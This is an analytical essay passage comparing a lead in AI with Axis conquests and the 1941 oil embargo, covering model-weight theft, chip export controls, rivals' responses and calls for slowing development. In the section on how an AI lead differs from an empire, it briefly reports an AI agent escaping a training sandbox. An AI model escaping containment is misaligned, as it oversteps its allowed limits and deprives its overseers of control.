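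The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rose by spreading a widely useful technology through their whole economy, and that they often did not dominate the newest industry. Germany led the world in synthetic dyes before 1914, but the United States pulled ahead by training large numbers of ordinary engineers, who put new machinery to use in many industries. Japan led in several kinds of electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States.

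Both arguments imply that the first country with powerful AI would be unlikely to dominate the world economy soon afterwards. They are weaker against the claim that progress in AI research compounds, because an AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals and factories to adopt them. An army might not have to wait either, if a small unit could use AI to break into an enemy's computers. AI may also be able to help organisations adopt it, unlike the electric motor, which couldn't help anyone redesign a factory.

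### Applying the ledger

Van Evera's test compares how useful a resource is for gaining others with what it takes to hold it. This table also includes how opponents respond.

| | Conquered territory, 1931–45 | A lead in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use in gaining more | High for Czech and western European industry, low for most Soviet land | High for further AI research, less certain for wealth or military power |
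| Cost of holding it | Garrisons, guerrilla war, repairs to wrecked mines and wells | Chips, electricity, security, and keeping control of the AI |
| Value to someone who takes it | Roughly half in western Europe, far less in the east | Almost full value for a copied model, if the thief has enough chips |
| What it depends on | Coal, imported materials, shipping | Chips, electricity, the supply routes for both |
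| Response of others | Alliances, rearmament, embargoes, bombing | More spending, copying, theft, possibly sabotage |

AI is most clearly useful for gaining more AI. It can also earn money, which buys more chips, but rivals with slightly worse models earn money too. The military case is harder to judge. A state that could disable a rival's computers might stop that rival's AI research, which would make the attacker's next gain easier, as the defeat of Czechoslovakia did for Germany. But defenders can use AI to find and repair the same weaknesses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against dangerous AI.

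Nothing in the 1930s closely resembled the copying of a trained AI model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run it. Germany got less out of a Belgian factory than Belgium would have, but a stolen model works as well for the thief as for its owner. The owner still has the model and has lost only the lead. If progress were very fast, a single stolen copy would be out of date within months, but a rival that could steal every new model would never fall far behind.

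The leaders' supplies could also be cut off. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing advanced models. Most of the advanced chips that provide it come from factories in Taiwan, less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese mainland. The American lead therefore depends on sea and air routes that China, the main rival, might be able to close, much as Japan's oil supply depended on vulnerable sea routes in 1943. Data centres are also vulnerable because they are large, hard to hide and dependent on the electricity grid. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it achieve dominance.

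The response of other states ruined Germany and Japan, but it may do less to an AI leader. In 1941 the Axis brought the United States, the world's largest economy, into the war against them. Today the United States leads in AI, and no outside power of similar size is waiting to join its opponents. The Allies also took eighteen months after France fell to go from half of Axis output to twice as much, which would be too slow if an AI lead became decisive within a year. But the Chinese government and Chinese companies began building competing models without waiting for anyone to achieve superintelligence, so much of the response is already under way.

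### Chip controls and the oil embargo

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to pass three more bills on the subject. Some people compare these controls with the American embargo that cut off Japan's oil in 1941.

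Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, told Barnhart in an interview that the old arguments over which grade of gasoline to sell Japan closely matched the arguments over which chip technology Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, should be able to buy. Barnhart replied only that such details occupy officials in the Treasury and the State Department, and that Roosevelt would never have worried about them. The interview apparently took place before the 2022 Beijing Olympics, and so before the broad chip controls.

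When Schneider's co-host asked for general lessons, Barnhart said that the United States should get as many people as possible into China, including journalists and private citizens, to find out how its leaders make decisions. He didn't advise for or against export controls. American officials had not understood how Japan's leaders made decisions. From 1931 to 1941 the State Department thought that Japan depended too heavily on imports to ever risk war with the United States. Japan did depend on imports, but it went to war anyway. Anyone who expects China to back down because it needs foreign chips is making the same inference.

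Losing access to foreign chips would hurt China more slowly than losing access to foreign oil hurt Japan. Ships and aircraft burn oil, so Japanese planners could work out roughly when Japan would run out. A chip works for years, and China makes some of its own. If all sales stopped tomorrow, China's AI would grow more slowly, but its ships could still sail. China therefore has a much weaker reason than Japan had to fight before a particular date. It also has better ways to retaliate without fighting. Japan supplied the silk that the American army used for parachutes, and the army was somewhat worried about losing it. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in motors, missiles and electronics, and it restricted exports of them during its trade dispute with the United States in 2025.

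Conquest would also help China less than it helped Japan. Japanese technicians had the captured oilfields producing again within two years. Taiwan's chip factories need machines, chemicals and skilled staff from several countries, so they would probably stop soon after an invasion. In Van Evera's terms, the transfer discount could be nearly total. But American AI companies would lose their main supplier, so China could still gain relative to the United States.

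The comparison looks more worrying given the aims of the two policies. Japan could have regained its oil by withdrawing from China. Supporters of chip controls mostly want to preserve a lead, and Anthropic, in its statement, urges democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. It is hard to see what China could offer in return for ending such controls. Monteiro and Debs's theory, in which a weaker state fights because a stronger one can hold back its growth, may describe chip controls better than it describes the 1930s, although war between nuclear powers would be a far less attractive option than the war in their model.

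Bonfatti and O'Rourke have applied their model to modern China, though they looked at shipping rather than chips. Much of China's trade passes through narrow waters, such as the Malacca Strait, that the American navy could close. They think this makes China's vulnerability a bigger worry than America's, and that China's expansion in the South China Sea may be dangerous but is not very surprising. Chip controls could add to China's fear of being cut off, because they show that the United States is willing to restrict what China can buy.

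### How an AI lead differs from an empire

An AI company can build its lead without taking it from anyone. Germany's neighbours could see its army cross a border, and several still responded late. Other governments may not know for months what a company's new model can do, so they are less likely to respond strongly at any given moment. They also have much less reason to, since the model takes nothing from people abroad until somebody uses it against them.

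The American monopoly on the atomic bomb may be a closer comparison than Manchuria. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own with help from stolen designs. The United States did not conquer the world in that time. But even this example lacks the most important feature of AI, its potential to help design better AI.

The owner of an AI model has no conquered population to feed, police or frighten into working. Much of the burden that Soviet territory placed on Germany came from the resistance of the people living there, which is not evidence about AI. The nearest equivalent would be an AI that its owner cannot control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from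 a sandbox, a closed system in which the company was training it. Controlling AI may therefore become a large burden for whoever holds the lead, but the history of occupation offers very little evidence about it.

Compounding gains could also exceed what opponents add in response. The hypothetical province in the earlier example yielded 40 units, took 15 to hold and led opponents to add 45, for a net loss of 20. If only its yield doubled, there would be a net gain of 20. If the opponents' response doubled as well, there would be a net loss of 25. Land rarely doubles its yield, so in the 1940s the response could exceed the gain. With AI, the result depends on whether rivals can use the same technology to speed up their own response. Chinese developers have done this well enough to stay within about a year of the leaders.

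### Can people who hold the belief slow down?

In late 2026 several people who had said that a lead in AI matters enormously also called for slower development. Amodei wrote in September that the industry should slow down, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve protection of the model's weights and to work on its alignment (getting it to behave as its developers intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later models. The same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

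These steps set the companies back somewhat. OpenAI describes its September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost", and six weeks is a ninth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead. But Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

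| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei wants to make law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

If these estimates are right, American companies could adopt even the longer wait and probably stay ahead of China, so modest restraint is compatible with the belief. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. No American lead is nearly that long, so he wants a pause and then an agreement with China. But if talks failed and China was determined to race, he would end the pause and resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

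A lead in AI can be used to argue for or against slowing down. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei worried that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing. A comfortable lead would give the leader time to be careful. Trump, by contrast, said he would rather not combine efforts with China "because we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies regard the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Still, Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

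There are also reasons to doubt the companies' restraint. Amodei says that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over the industry's safety practices, but admits that it also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race too. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) jokingly points out that Altman, who runs OpenAI, could do something about it himself. OpenAI's proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, and what would happen to a company that broke it.

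In 1937, Ishiwara's belief in captured resources gave him a reason to want years of peace, but he could not make his colleagues wait with him. Similarly, Amodei and Altman can delay their own models, but not each other's or China's. In 1941, Japan's navy minister had grave doubts about war but would not state them openly. By contrast, the heads of competing AI companies have said publicly that they want to go more slowly, which makes it easier for any one of them to ask for binding rules.

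### Which lessons carry over

The clearest lesson is that an estimate of what a lead in AI would yield is incomplete without an estimate of how rivals would respond. Occupied Europe paid for about a quarter of Germany's war, but Germany still lost because its conquests brought in opponents who added more to the other side. The history also shows that a state can go to war with an opponent it depends on for vital supplies. Japan did so in 1941, though one case can't show how likely this is.

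The history gives weaker support to the idea that leaders usually overrate what a resource will do for them. Van Evera thinks they do, but his evidence is largely about territory, and Germany and Japan are famous because they failed so badly. American expansion across North America added enormously to American power, and Hitler wanted land on the same scale for Germany. Someone who studied only the American conquest would find the belief that captured resources add to power sensible. Japan's fear of being cut off from supplies was self-fulfilling, but that doesn't prove an AI race will be. Whether it is depends on how Chinese leaders interpret what the United States does, which Barnhart thinks Americans should be trying to find out.

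Underrating a resource that really is cumulative would also be dangerous. The common liberal view that nationalism makes conquest unprofitable was wrong about occupied France and Belgium. If American leaders had relied on it in 1940, they would have had less reason to arm Britain, and Germany would have had longer to organise what it had taken. People who assume that AI will spread slowly and evenly, as electricity did, could make a similar mistake if advances in AI research really do speed up further advances. They might leave one company or government with a lead that nobody had prepared to limit, and forming a coalition afterwards, the usual remedy, might come too late.
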